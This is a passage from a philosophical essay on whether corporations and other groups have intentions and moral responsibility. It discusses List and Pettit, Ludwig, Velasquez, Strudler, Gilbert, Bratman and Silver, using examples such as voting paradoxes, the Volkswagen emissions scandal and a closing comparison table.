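The firm doesn't need a mind for this to happen. Porello mentions three smoke sensors that set off an alarm when most of them detect smoke. Suppose each unit also measures heat and carbon monoxide, and the alarm goes off when most units detect smoke, most detect heat and most detect carbon monoxide. If each unit fails to detect a different one of the three, the alarm goes off although no unit has detected them all. This alarm has the same structure as the employees' vote, but nobody would say the alarm has attitudes of its own.

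List and Pettit can accept this, because they also expect a group agent to keep its decisions consistent with its earlier ones, as the bottling company does and the alarm does not. When the firm buys insurance next year, Karim will have to argue from the premise that the danger is serious, which he thinks is false. But an individual, either Karim or a chair who has read the minutes, still has to notice that the new policy wouldn't fit the old vote. Critics of Pettit have found this puzzling, because a group is supposed to become an agent by correcting its inconsistencies, but it seems the group would already have to be an agent to correct them. The natural answer is that the members correct them, which makes it harder to say what the group contributes.

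### Whether the members' intentions are enough

Kirk Ludwig thinks that only people have intentions. He replies to the argument from voting by saying that the members intend to follow the procedure. Joan opposes buying the guard, but she has agreed with Karim and Lou to do whatever the three votes require. Once the votes are in, all three intend to give up their pay rises. Similarly, suppose two flatmates toss a coin over the washing-up. The loser doesn't want to do it, and may think it isn't her turn, but she intends to do it as she fills the sink, and we don't have to suppose that the pair as a group intends it too.

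I think this reply is right about the example as List and Pettit tell it. No employee wants the firm's decision, but it doesn't follow that no employee intends it. A defender of group attitudes could object that an intention to follow the procedure isn't about electrocution, so it can't explain why the firm bought a guard and not a new kettle. But Ludwig can also cite what the employees believed. Joan and Lou thought the danger was serious, Karim and Lou thought the guard would work, and Joan and Karim thought the loss was bearable. Together with the agreed rule, these beliefs completely explain the purchase.

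The reply also raises the question of why the three members don't just drop the rule if they all oppose the purchase. In a firm that small, one of them would presumably say that the purchase was a mistake, and the others would agree. The decision is more likely to stand if the members never find out that they all oppose it, if they care more about keeping to their rules than about this one result, or if someone else imposed the rule on them. List and Pettit's examples of groups that have to reason from premises include trusts that follow written instructions and corporations that must comply with policies their shareholders have endorsed.

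It is less clear what Ludwig should say about people who never agreed to the procedure. A payroll clerk who joins the firm in March may withhold the rise because her supervisor told her to, without knowing there was a vote. She intends to do her job but has no intention about the guard. Ludwig has to explain her case with his wider theory of how one person can act for a group.

### Copp's cases

David Copp has used similar cases to argue about obligation and blame. In one, a university committee votes on whether a candidate deserves tenure, which depends on several criteria, and the members' votes on the criteria point to a different result from their votes on tenure itself. Copp thinks such a committee can be at fault even if each member judged reasonably. In another kind of case, an official's personal obligations conflict with what her institution ought to do. The institution might then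 have a duty to act even though she, all things considered, ought not to carry out that duty.

Copp called the general claim the collective moral autonomy thesis. Ludwig and the philosopher Seumas Miller both criticised it in 2007, and Copp answered them in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). Botting (2011) proposed a compromise in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*. He defends Copp's position against objections but considers it a fairly weak form of autonomy. In his view, one can accept it and still explain what groups do in terms of individuals and keep ordinary ideas about individual responsibility.

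If Copp is right about the tenure committee, a group can be at fault without any member being at fault. But showing that the committee *wanted* the wrong result takes a further argument, since a fault in reasoning is not a desire.

### A judgment is not yet a want

List and Pettit's theorem is about judgments, which they define as accepting or rejecting a proposition and distinguish from preferences and degrees of confidence. When the employees' votes imply that the firm should give up the pay rise, the firm has at most judged that it should. People often judge that they should see a dentist but don't want to and don't make an appointment. Similarly, the firm might record its decision and never order the guard. On French's later account, the vote is an intention only if the firm goes on to act on it, for example by signing a contract with an electrician and changing the payroll, but then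 the contract and the payroll are as much evidence of the intention as the vote is.

The employees in the example also disagree less about what they want than they seem to. All three want to avoid electrocution at a price they can bear, and they have agreed on what would justify the purchase. They disagree about how dangerous the wiring is, whether the guard works and what they can afford. So the firm has chosen to buy a guard that none of them favours buying, although they all share the goal it is meant to serve.

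When a group votes on the ends themselves, it can adopt a combination of aims that no member has. Suppose three partners in an architects' practice vote on whether to grow, whether to stay in their home town and whether to remain independent. Each aim passes by two votes to one, with a different partner against it each time, so the practice adopts all three although no partner wants all three. Porello thinks his approach could in principle cover desires and intentions as well as beliefs. But he also follows List in distinguishing an aggregate attitude, which only combines what individuals think, from a corporate attitude, which belongs to a group that is an agent in its own right. The architects' vote produces an aggregate attitude, and we would have to show separately that the practice is an agent before calling that attitude corporate.

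### How often companies decide like this

Most companies probably don't vote on premises often. Boards usually vote on a resolution, such as a motion to buy the guard, and each director may have different reasons for supporting it. Many other decisions fall to one manager, who doesn't need to combine her opinion with anyone else's. Discussion also changes people's minds before they vote, and directors who foresee a problem can amend the proposal. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit's conditions don't naturally describe how groups form their judgments, and dispute that group agents of this kind are widespread.

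But companies often divide a decision among departments, which can have the same effect without a vote. Suppose a manufacturer will launch a new heater if the chief engineer certifies that it is safe and the head of sales certifies that people will buy it. The chief engineer is sure it is safe but thinks it won't sell. The head of sales already has the orders but doubts that it is safe because he has heard about a fire during testing. Each certifies only the question assigned to them, so the heater goes on sale although both think this is a mistake.

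This case needs only two questions. The earlier proof that someone must support the conclusion doesn't apply, because it relied on majorities and here one person decides each question alone. Neither person can easily object, since the engineer would have to overrule the head of sales about sales, and he would have to overrule her about safety. Ludwig's reply is also weaker here, because Joan, Karim and Lou all meant to carry out whatever their votes required, while the engineer may only have meant to fill in her form truthfully. If the company's software releases a product as soon as both forms are in, perhaps nobody intends to launch this heater.

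## The view that only people have intentions

If nobody intended to launch the heater, someone who believes companies have minds can still say that the manufacturer did. Someone who thinks only people have intentions has to say that the heater went on sale without anyone intending it. This is less odd than it sounds, because traffic jams form every morning although no driver intends one, and we explain them by where each driver was trying to go. Likewise, the heater was launched because the chief engineer and the head of sales each filled in a form on purpose, and a programmer had written the software that waits for both forms.

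Manuel Velasquez and Kirk Ludwig would both explain it roughly this way. Velasquez argues from what it takes to act intentionally, and Ludwig from what we commit ourselves to when we talk about companies. Alan Strudler reaches a similar conclusion about large companies, though he grants that groups can have minds.

### Moving one's own body

In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), Velasquez, a business ethicist, held that moral responsibility for an act belongs to the agent in whom it "originates". Leaving negligence and omissions aside, he thought an act originates in an agent only if she formed the intention or plan to bring it about, possibly with other people's help, and carried out the plan through bodily movements she directly controlled, the way people control their own arms and legs.

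Suppose the bottling company's purchasing manager signs a contract for a year's supply of glass. Her hand moves because she decides to move it. Another manager may have told her to sign, but she could have refused. The contract therefore originates in her and anyone who planned it with her. Velasquez concluded that a company, as something distinct from its members, has no mind to form a plan and no body to carry it out.

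An obvious objection is that people often act through other people's bodies. A man who hires a killer is guilty of murder although he never touches the victim. But he moved his own body when he telephoned the killer, and a company never makes even that first movement. Every instruction for the glass contract, back to the first, came from somebody's mouth or hand.

A better reply is that an agent can do some things without moving. David Copp developed a theory of "secondary" actions, which Patricia Werhane applied to companies. On her account, as *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* explains it, a company can act, but only through people who act on its behalf. Similarly, in law, if a court-appointed guardian sells the house of a man in a coma, the man is the seller even though he hasn't moved. But nobody would say that he intended to sell it. So a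 company may be able to do things without a body, but it doesn't follow that it can intend them.

Velasquez's condition about bodies may also be stricter than he needs. A completely paralysed woman who writes emails through a brain implant plainly intends to send them, though she moves no part of her body. Velasquez could count the implant as part of her body because she controls it directly, but then her intention depends on having a mind that can form plans and control something. He and French disagree about whether a company's votes, budgets and contracts can amount to forming a plan, so a company's lack of a body doesn't settle whether it can have intentions.

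Twenty years later, in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez argued that companies have intentions only in the "as-if" sense described by the philosopher John Searle. A gardener may say that her lawn is thirsty, and she is right that it needs water, but the lawn doesn't want anything. Velasquez held that people ascribe as-if intentions to companies either descriptively or prescriptively. In the descriptive case, they mean that a company behaves as it would if it had the intention. In the prescriptive case, they mean that the company should be treated as if it had the intention, which is presumably what a court does when it counts a manager's intent as the company's.

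Dennett would reject the contrast between as-if intentions and real ones, so he and Velasquez can agree about everything a company does and still disagree about whether it has intentions. He was even willing to say that someone who makes an apple tree blossom in late autumn by lighting a small fire under it has tricked the tree into "thinking it's spring." *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points out that having intentions in this sense doesn't make the tree, or a company, a moral agent.

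Velasquez also thought that the main argument for a separate company agent makes an elementary mistake about parts and wholes. The argument is that some things are true of the company but not of any of its members, so the company must be an agent distinct from them. But a choir can sing a four-part chord that no single singer can, and we don't conclude that the choir is an extra singer. Velasquez held that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a company does. His article cites newspaper reports about National Semiconductor, a chipmaker that pleaded guilty in 1984 after faking tests, which particular people must have faked.

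Defenders of group agents could answer that no singer opposes the chord, whereas Joan, Karim and Lou all opposed the purchase that their votes required. But the fire alarm with three units has the same structure as their vote, and it isn't an agent.

In *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, a recent argument for company agents, Tallant and Pouryousefi observe that philosophical theories of trust generally require the trusted party to be a moral agent. They present evidence that people speak and behave as if they trust companies, and argue that this amounts to taking a realist view of companies as moral agents. For example, a saver who has never met anyone at her bank may feel betrayed if the bank cheats her, though people don't usually feel betrayed by a faulty ladder. Velasquez could accept this as a description of how people behave, but reply that the saver may be trusting whoever works at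 the bank, or the regulators who watch them. The evidence shows that people naturally treat companies as agents, which they could do even if companies weren't agents.

Velasquez's remaining argument in 1983 was that blame and punishment directed at a company must also fall on its members, some of whom may be innocent. The usual answer is that harming someone isn't the same as punishing them. When a court jails a father, his children suffer, but the court hasn't punished them.

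On Velasquez's account, the insurer's rule about paper receipts originated with the three managers who planned it in 1998 and the programmers who typed it in. If nobody at the insurer supports the rule now, then "the insurer wants to refuse these claims" is true only in the as-if sense. If the software starts to reject photographs as well, somebody must have changed it and presumably intended at least that change. His account is less useful for understanding the employees who just leave the rule in place, because that is an omission, and his two conditions weren't meant to cover omissions.

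### Roles, proxies and shareholders

Ludwig starts with the facts that make a company look like an agent in its own right. A company can outlast its staff, own a warehouse, employ people who may include its shareholders, and merge with another company, which no two people can do. It is hard to see how all this could be true if "the company" were only a name for certain people.

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig gives what he calls a deflationary account of talk about what companies do. On this account, sentences about a company's actions can be true, but they commit us to much less than they seem to.

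His account relies on positions he calls status roles. Some things have a function only because people accept that they have it. A banknote can pay for a meal because everyone treats it as money, and it does this without having any intentions. A referee also has her function only because the players accept it, but she can perform it only by making decisions. Her position is a status role because she fulfils its function partly by acting intentionally. Company directors, purchasing managers and payroll clerks have status roles too.

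Some of these roles allow one person to act for another. When a solicitor with the right authority signs the contract for a house, her client has agreed to buy it, even if he is asleep. She is his proxy agent. In the same way, the purchasing manager's signature on the glass contract commits the bottling company because people accept a rule that it does. The manager needs a mind to sign, and so do the people who accept the rule, but we don't have to suppose that anything else has one.

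The manager must be acting for somebody, and Ludwig says it is the shareholders. On his view the company is its shareholders, organised so that they can act through directors, managers and other employees. If a shareholder is itself a company, we look at who owns that company's shares, and so on until we get to people.

This explains the facts he started with. If the company is its shareholders, it can survive a complete change of staff. It can also survive a complete change of shareholders, because a word for a group can refer to different people at different times. The England cricket team played its first Test match in 1877 and is still playing, with different players. The shareholders own the warehouse together, under rules that allow only their proxies to sell it. A shareholder who drives one of the company's vans works for a group she belongs to, as the paid secretary of a tennis club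 may do, rather than employing herself. Two groups of shareholders can become one group with a single board, although two people can't become one person.

Ludwig can also explain the case of the payroll clerk who joined the firm in March and withheld the pay rise without knowing about the vote. A proxy doesn't have to share, or even know, the purpose of what she does. A courier who delivers a sealed letter of resignation can end somebody's employment while meaning only to deliver a letter. The clerk intends to do her job, and under the accepted rules, doing it counts as the firm withholding the rise.

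He can say something similar about the heater. If the rules count the two completed forms as the company's decision to launch, then the company launched it, even though nobody intended a launch.

The claim about shareholders is the weakest part of the account. Macey and Strine (2020) reject a similar idea in *Citizens United*, the 2010 case about political spending by companies, in which the majority of the US Supreme Court treated corporations as "associations of citizens". They argue that a corporation is legally autonomous and conceptually distinct from its shareholders. Ludwig could answer that people create this separateness by accepting rules, such as the rule that a shareholder doesn't have to pay the company's debts. But many shareholders own their shares through a pension fund and couldn't name the companies they partly own, so it is strange to say that they bought a year's supply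 of glass.

Pettit makes a related point in his chapter on the conversable corporation. We can say that what a club does, its members do. But a corporation has no class of members we can identify it with in the same way, so he thinks we have little option but to talk about it as something separate. Companies owned by a foundation are an especially clear example, because in some countries a foundation has no owners, so tracing the company's ownership never leads to any people.

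Ludwig could give up this claim and keep most of his theory. When a man dies, his executor sells his house and pays his debts, and lawyers say that the estate sold the house. The estate isn't the dead man or his heirs, so we have to talk about it as something separate. Still, the executor acts for it under accepted rules, and nobody thinks the estate wants anything. A company could likewise be distinct from its shareholders, and we still wouldn't need to give it a mind to explain what it does.

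Ludwig admits that none of this rules out a company being an agent. If he is right, we can explain the true things people say about companies without supposing that companies have minds, which removes one reason for believing that they do. A company might still meet the conditions for being an agent, as List and Pettit think some do, but we would have to look at how it works to find out.

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, discusses how we should look for a group's intentions. Followers of Dennett could ascribe beliefs and goals to a company from its behaviour alone, just as we interpret a person without studying her brain. Corver accepts that collectives have intentional states, but argues that the main evidence for them should be what the individual members involved in the group's internal processes believe and intend. In practice this is close to Ludwig's approach, since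 an investigator would start with the purchasing manager either way. But Corver thinks the investigator would also be learning about the company's intentions, while Ludwig thinks she could stop at the manager's.

Lars Moen goes further than Corver. In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024), he uses his earlier point about strategic voting to argue that members control which attitudes their group forms, so we can't hold the group responsible on the grounds that its members are not. This argument works for Ana, who could see how the other directors of the bakery chain would vote. It is less convincing for the chief engineer, who could have stopped the heater only by lying on a safety form.

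According to Ludwig, the insurer's rule lasts because its present employees each accept that claims staff must apply the rules in the software until someone with authority changes them. Each employee also intends to do her job. When a claims employee refuses a claim, her refusal counts as the insurer's. This doesn't require anyone to want the refusals, just as a referee can enforce an offside rule that she and both teams dislike.

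### Which people make up the company

Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, avoids the dispute about whether groups can have minds because he thinks it might not be settled for a very long time. He grants that some groups have beliefs and intentions, and that these can differ from their members'. He then asks which people make up the group that did wrong. He once held the opposite view, in an article with William Laufer, who he says still holds it.

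Strudler's main example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which became public in 2015. Volkswagen engineers, directed by managers, had developed "defeat devices" that made its diesel cars seem much cleaner during official emissions tests than they were on the road. Governments in many countries were fooled, and Volkswagen sold cars that harmed public health far more than cars within the legal limits would have. Strudler presumes that some people died as a result. The company paid billions over the scandal.

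The vast majority of Volkswagen's employees, such as those who fitted windscreens, cleaned floors or served lunch, had no part in the scheme, which the people running it hid from them. This counts against saying that Volkswagen itself cheated, even though the engineers and managers behind the scheme were acting in their official roles. Strudler says that most employees also had no way of knowing about the wrongdoing in the cases of the Ford Pinto, a car with a defective petrol tank, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed eleven people.

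Strudler thinks that if Volkswagen is a group agent, it must include employees such as its cleaners as well as its managers. If it included only the managers, he argues, blaming the company would add nothing to blaming them. So something must unite the managers and the cleaners into one agent.

Strudler compares the company to a ship with oars. Three pirates have seized it and enslaved the crew. The pirates agree to go south and one of them turns the wheel, while the crew are busy scrubbing the deck and don't notice. Strudler grants that the three pirates may be a group agent. But he denies that the crew are part of whatever turned the ship, because they didn't take part in the decision, didn't authorise it and didn't unknowingly help to carry it out. If being on board were enough, the prisoners in the brig and the parrots would also be part of the agent.

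The comparison doesn't quite fit Volkswagen. The crew did nothing to turn the ship, but production-line workers built the rigged cars without knowing it. This may not matter much, since a postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb isn't part of the plot. But Strudler can't just point out that the crew did nothing. He has to argue that unknowing help doesn't make the workers part of the scheme.

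Strudler considers several things that might unite the employees. One is Pettit's claim that the other members of a corporation commit themselves to stand behind what its spokespersons say. Strudler replies that a Volkswagen electrician accepts orders about wiring and very little else. She could rightly complain if her supervisor told her to serve lunch. She has no say over which cars the company makes, so she can't give anyone else authority over that. She also has no reason to commit herself to a crime she doesn't know about. Even workers who know what their firm is doing may oppose it. Someone at an arms company might protest against its exports at the weekend and return to work on Monday because she needs the money.

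Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, requires less than a promise from a group agent's members. They must intentionally acquiesce in the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", but this need not always be voluntary. The woman at the arms company and the electrician both acquiesce in this sense. Neither has to approve of everything the company does, or even hear about it. Similarly, a conscript who hates the war and knows nothing of the general's plans is still part of the invading army.

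But the enslaved crew acquiesce as well. They row intentionally, though not voluntarily, when the pirates tell them to. Pettit could accept that the whole ship's company is a group agent that headed south, and add that being a member of a group agent doesn't make someone guilty of what it does. This seems tolerable, since we don't blame a conscript for an invasion. But it shows how little Pettit's condition requires, and someone who shares Strudler's reaction to the pirate ship will probably think it requires too little.

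French argued that employees are united by their places in a decision structure. Strudler objects, much as Donaldson did, that an organizational chart may be only a piece of paper. He could draw one that includes himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, but if he then painted graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the three of them wouldn't have done it together. Volkswagen's chart, however, did govern who gave orders to whom.

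Strudler's better example against French is Gustav, who trims trees on Volkswagen's payroll. The company fires him and then hires his new firm to trim the same trees. If employment determines who belongs to the company, then trimming the trees stopped being Volkswagen's act when Gustav was fired, although he does the same work under the same direction. Strudler finds this arbitrary. He makes a similar objection to Bratman, who counts employees as part of an organisation even if they follow its rules without supporting them. As a contractor, Gustav also follows Volkswagen's rules when he asks security to let him in and asks the finance office to pay him.

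Most things have some unclear boundaries, though. We can't say exactly when a sandwich becomes part of the person who has eaten it, but that is no reason to doubt that she exists. Gustav may just be a borderline case.

Another reply is that supervenience, as List and Pettit use the term, doesn't require every member to take part. A change in a company's attitudes may depend on a change in only a few members. When a woman signs a cheque, we say that she signed it, not that her hand did, even though her left foot did nothing. Strudler would ask what makes the cleaner part of Volkswagen in the way that the foot is part of the woman. The foot shares a blood supply with the hand, but the cleaner may share only an employer with the engineers.

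It may be a mistake to look for the company's parts among its people. Rozeboom, in *Corporate Sincerity*, defines a corporate agent by the kind of rules that organise it. It has rules about what members should do, and procedures or offices for revising and enforcing those rules. By this test Volkswagen is a candidate and the crowd driving to the coast isn't, and we don't need to decide about Gustav first. Rozeboom's example is Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft shops that asked for a religious exemption from paying for certain contraceptives. Its critics and supporters both asked whether the company "really meant it". But a single family controlled Hobby Lobby, so they may have been asking about the family. Asking the same question about Volkswagen would be a better test.

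Strudler himself argues that a large company contains several group agents, none of which is the company. A marketing manager negotiates her budget, makes plans with other departments and has some say in the rules. The people she does this with may form a group with intentions, and so may the accountants or the researchers. At Volkswagen, the managers and the engineers they enlisted could have been a group agent that cheated. Strudler concludes that prosecutors should pursue such groups and individuals instead of corporations, although he would still let any payment come from the company's funds.

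Volkswagen is in one respect an awkward example for Strudler, because German law gives workers a voice in running large companies, so its employees may have been less like the pirates' crew than most employees are. Strudler acknowledges this, but doubts how much control the law gives workers and points out that large American companies seldom give them a similar voice.

Strudler would look for people at the insurer who make decisions together about the receipts rule. The three managers of 1998 may have been a group agent, but they have retired. Staff who only apply the rule don't belong to a group agent, so if nobody ever discusses it, no agent now intends the refusals. If a few managers met to decide what to do about photographs, they might form a new group. Strudler grants that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', so that group could intend to refuse the claims even if every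 manager in it thought the rule was silly. In that case a committee, not the company, would intend something that no employee wants.

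## Positions between a company mind and individual minds

Strudler doesn't try to explain how a committee could intend something that none of its members wants. Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman try to explain it by looking at how people's commitments or plans fit together, without supposing that the group has a consciousness of its own. Kenneth Silver thinks a company can act even if it has no intentions.

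### Committing to a goal together

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, describes Marta and José walking to the bank together. Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway so that they will give up the trip. José also hopes they will give up, and plans to complain about his knee. Neither personally wants to get to the bank, but Gilbert thinks getting there is still *their* goal. If José stops walking, Marta is entitled to demand an explanation, but a passer-by is not.

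On Gilbert's definition, two people have a collective goal if and only if they are jointly committed to endorse that goal as a body. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, compares this kind of commitment to an individual's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the cafe on a whim, because her decision stands until she changes her mind. A joint commitment constrains two people in a similar way, but normally neither can cancel it alone. They create it when they openly express their readiness to be committed together and both know that they have done so, as when one asks "Shall we dance?" and the other answers "Yes! Let's."

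People endorse a goal "as a body" when they together speak and act as a single person with that goal would. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty mustn't look amazed when he says he is about to prove an important theorem, whatever she privately thinks. Gilbert calls such people a plural subject, but she does not mean that they form a new centre of consciousness. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) likewise holds that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body.

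Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, points out that a company may aim at a sales figure that none of its managers or board members aims at, because the figure is a compromise. Suppose one director wants sales to grow by 5 percent, another by 8 and a third by 15, and they settle on 9. None of them favoured that aim, and they reached it without voting on any linked questions. Stoutland thinks that such an aim belongs to the company itself. Gilbert can say that the directors are jointly committed to it, so the other two can rebuke the third if he tells a journalist that the company is aiming for 15 percent.

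Most employees had no part in setting the target. Gilbert allows for joint commitments among people who have never heard of one another, and she allows the parties to authorise one of them to decide for all. So perhaps a new employee joins in the company's commitments by signing her contract. It wouldn't matter that she signed only because she needed the money, since Gilbert thinks an agreement binds the parties whatever the circumstances in which they made it.

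A warehouse packer agrees to pack what her supervisor tells her to pack, in return for wages. He can rebuke her for leaving early, but not for hoping that the company misses its sales target. People who merely took a job have probably committed to doing it, not to endorsing the company's goals, though a member of a workers' cooperative may have agreed to more. If employees have committed only to doing their jobs, the joint commitment belongs to the board, and some further rule is needed to make the board's goal the company's.

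A more basic objection is that imitating someone who has a goal isn't the same as having one. Two flatmates could agree to behave, while their landlord visits, like one person who loves his wallpaper, without anyone loving it. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, mentions Gilbert's reply about belief, which is that an individual's belief may have features that a group's belief lacks, so their absence doesn't show that the group isn't really believing. The reply seems more convincing for intentions than for wants. A board committed to 9 percent has to budget for it and reject plans that would get in the way, and that is much of what being settled on something involves. It is harder to say what favouring 9 percent would add.

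### Plans that fit together

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, doubts that shared intentions always involve obligations. He imagines people who have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, and who insist that they owe each other nothing but could still play together in a string quartet. Gilbert can reply that she doesn't mean moral obligations, and that if the viola player walked out mid-performance, the others would be in a position to object. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman answers that we can build a shared intention out of individuals' ordinary plans, without a special kind of commitment. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, questions whether Bratman's theory assumes less than Gilbert's.

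Bratman's own example is a trip to Boston. Suppose Nina and Omar are the travellers. They share an intention to go if five things are true:

- Each intends that they both go.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out Nina's locking Omar in the boot of her car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans will mesh and that they will respond to each other along the way.
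- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
- All of this is out in the open between them.

Bratman claims only that these conditions are sufficient, so people might also share an intention in some other way. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) shows why the plans have to mesh. Two people are cooking dinner, and one wants to add water to the pan while the other prefers wine. If the second secretly swaps the water for wine, they have both helped cook the dinner, but not in a way they both planned.

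Malle and Knobe found that speakers mostly use "intend" for what a person will do herself, so it may seem odd that Nina can intend that *they* go. Bratman relies on the fourth condition to answer this. Omar will keep to the plan if Nina does, so her intention helps settle whether they both go.

Nina and Omar can have different reasons for the trip, but each has to intend it. This requirement excludes any case in which nobody intends what the group does. It also excludes most workplaces, as Shapiro argues with an example about house painters. Abel pays Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is leaving, and Baker says he doesn't mind because he will be paid anyway. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, they will have intentionally painted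 it together. Many employees of a large company likewise do their part for the pay, without intending the joint result.

### From shared plans to company procedures

In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman explains a company's intentions through its social rules, rather than as a larger version of the intention a few people share when they take a trip together. He starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a social rule exists when people regularly behave in some way and treat it as a standard for themselves and others. For Bratman, treating something as a standard means sharing a policy of following it. Some of these rules are procedures for settling what the institution will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives his example of a company, Medic Supply, whose procedures produce a decision to send medical supplies to a certain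 country. Staff then look for ways to carry out the decision and turn down plans that conflict with it, as a person does with an intention. Bratman concludes that the decision is the company's intention.

The result of a procedure qualifies only if it meets Bratman's further conditions, which Brown (2025) lists in *Bratman on institutional agency*. The decision must be consistent with the institution's other decisions, unless an authorised rule settles the conflict. It must also tend to shape what people in the institution then think and do, which limits how far they can disagree about the relevant facts and means, unless something compensates. If half the staff at Medic Supply think the harbour is open and book ships, while the other half think it is closed and cancel them, the decision isn't guiding their work.

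Nobody has to agree with the decision itself, and many employees don't have to share the policy of following the procedure. Bratman distinguishes a kernel of people who share it from a penumbra of people who go along for other reasons, such as pay, convenience or fear of sanctions. In a review of the book, Roth (2023) suggests that the kernel for the main rules of procedure could be just a governing body. A board that shares a policy of abiding by its own votes might therefore be enough, if everyone else mostly complies. Baker would be in the penumbra. Strudler would still ask what makes him part of the company, but the company could have intentions without a precise answer to that question.

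Bratman's procedures serve some of the same functions as French's decision structure, but he doesn't require a decision to fit the company's policy or to have any reason behind it. At Medic Supply, some people support the shipment because it will reduce suffering, others because of promises to donors or legal requirements. The company doesn't have to decide which of these is its reason. Roth wonders whether anything can be an intention without a background of other mental states that make sense of it. Bratman replies that this background exists, spread among the participants. On his view, a company can therefore intend to send the supplies without wanting anything they would achieve.

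Brown objects that we need to know a company's reasons before we can praise or blame it. She imagines an oil company that decides to reduce its activity in a river delta "in order to safeguard birdlife". Its real reason is to attract investors who care about the environment. The company does look after the birds, because those investors check on them. Bratman allows a decision to include a further aim, and the official aim of this decision is to safeguard the birds. But Brown thinks the company deserves no credit for protecting them.

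Bratman could reply that the wording of a decision isn't the only evidence of its purpose. If the investors lost interest in birds and the company went straight back to drilling, its reason was money. We could find this out from what employees did and which proposals got through the procedures, without supposing that the company has a separate mind. But Bratman would then have to give up the idea that the procedure's output alone determines the company's reason. Brown's objection seems stronger against Bratman's account of why companies act than against his claim that they have intentions.

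### Acting for reasons without a mind

Silver begins with the standard theory of action, which descends from Davidson. On this theory, something a person does is an action if it is caused in the right way by mental events that embody her reasons or give her access to them. For example, she walks to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside. A company would therefore need mental states to act, and the usual argument that it has them is the functionalist one that whatever functions as a belief is a belief. Velasquez and Ludwig, among others, reject this, and Silver tries to make the dispute unnecessary.

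Silver argues that mental states matter to action because they make a person sensitive to reasons, and that anything else that did this would serve just as well. He therefore replaces "mental events" in the theory of action with "internal events". In a company, the members can make the company sensitive to reasons. In Silver's account of Amazon's purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods, analysts looked for companies to buy because acquisitions fitted Amazon's strategy, and directors considered the proposal in light of that strategy. Amazon would not have bought Whole Foods if the price had been too high. Its behaviour thus depended on reasons for and against the purchase, and Silver concludes that Amazon acted for those reasons.

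This is a kind of functionalism too, but Silver thinks it is easier to accept. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China organised so that they interacted like the neurons in a brain. Many people feel sure that the nation as a whole would not be in pain. Silver doubts that anyone would feel equally sure that it wasn't acting for reasons, because acting for a reason doesn't have to feel like anything.

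Silver argues that companies can act even if they have no minds, though he doesn't deny that they have them. If they have none, it is strictly false that Amazon *wanted* to be in the grocery business. Silver also hesitates to call a mindless company's action "intentional", though he thinks it would have what matters most about intentional action, since it would succeed or fail by the standard of the company's reasons. He doesn't count everything a company does as a corporate action. If managers push through a takeover that the company has no reason to make, the company has made the takeover, but this is not a corporate action.

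The Amazon example still relies mostly on employees' thoughts, so it may seem to depend on minds after all. Silver replies that these are not Amazon's thoughts. He adds that software could take in a firm's market position, work out the best strategy and issue instructions that employees would only carry out.

It is harder to explain why a high price should give *Amazon* a reason not to buy if Amazon doesn't want to make money. Silver points out that a company with no strategy may still file its annual report because the law requires it to. The example works because something without desires can have duties, just as a dead man's estate can have debts. But no law required Amazon to buy a grocery chain. Silver has to say that adopting a strategy also gives a company reasons, and he may need something like Gilbert's commitments or Bratman's procedures to explain how.

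If Silver is right, a company's lack of a mind doesn't automatically excuse it. Some theories of responsibility require only the ability to recognise and respond to reasons. Others also require the agent to be able to answer for what it did, and Silver follows Pettit in thinking that a company can do this through an authorised spokesperson. But some philosophers think that responsibility requires consciousness, feelings such as guilt, or caring about morality, and a mindless company would not meet these requirements. Silver also grants that someone would have to show that the company has enough control over its actions. A mindless company also couldn't have the "conscious object" that purpose requires under the *Model Penal Code*.

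### What the three accounts imply for the four cases

| | Gilbert | Bratman | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery chain opens a shop that every director opposes | The directors are jointly committed to opening it | The chain intends to open it, if the vote guides what people do next | The chain acts for reasons, but need not want the shop |
| The toy company sells poisonous rings | Nobody has committed to any view about the poison | It intends to sell the rings, not to poison anyone | It sells the rings for reasons, but poisons children unintentionally |
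| The insurer applies a rule that no one there supports | It depends on whether the present managers have openly endorsed the rule | It intends the refusals, if its procedures still uphold the rule | It isn't responding to the old fraud, which has ended |
| The delivery firm's van hits a cyclist | Nobody has committed to harming anyone | No procedure produced a decision to harm anyone | The firm does it unintentionally |

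Bratman's limit on disagreement could matter in the bakery case. Carla thinks the chain can't find staff for the shop in Hull. If she is in charge of hiring and never advertises the jobs, and nobody steps in, the vote may not become an intention.

The toy company would know about the danger if a company's evidence included everything that any employee knew. Brown gives a reason to doubt that it does. A man in a university department harasses a colleague, and only the two of them know. The department has excellent complaint procedures, but she decides to handle the matter in her own way. It sounds wrong to say that the department has evidence of the harassment and is ignoring it. The toy company differs in that a careful firm would presumably have had some way for its chemist's warning to reach its designer. That makes it easier to call the company negligent, but it doesn't show that the company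 knew about the danger.

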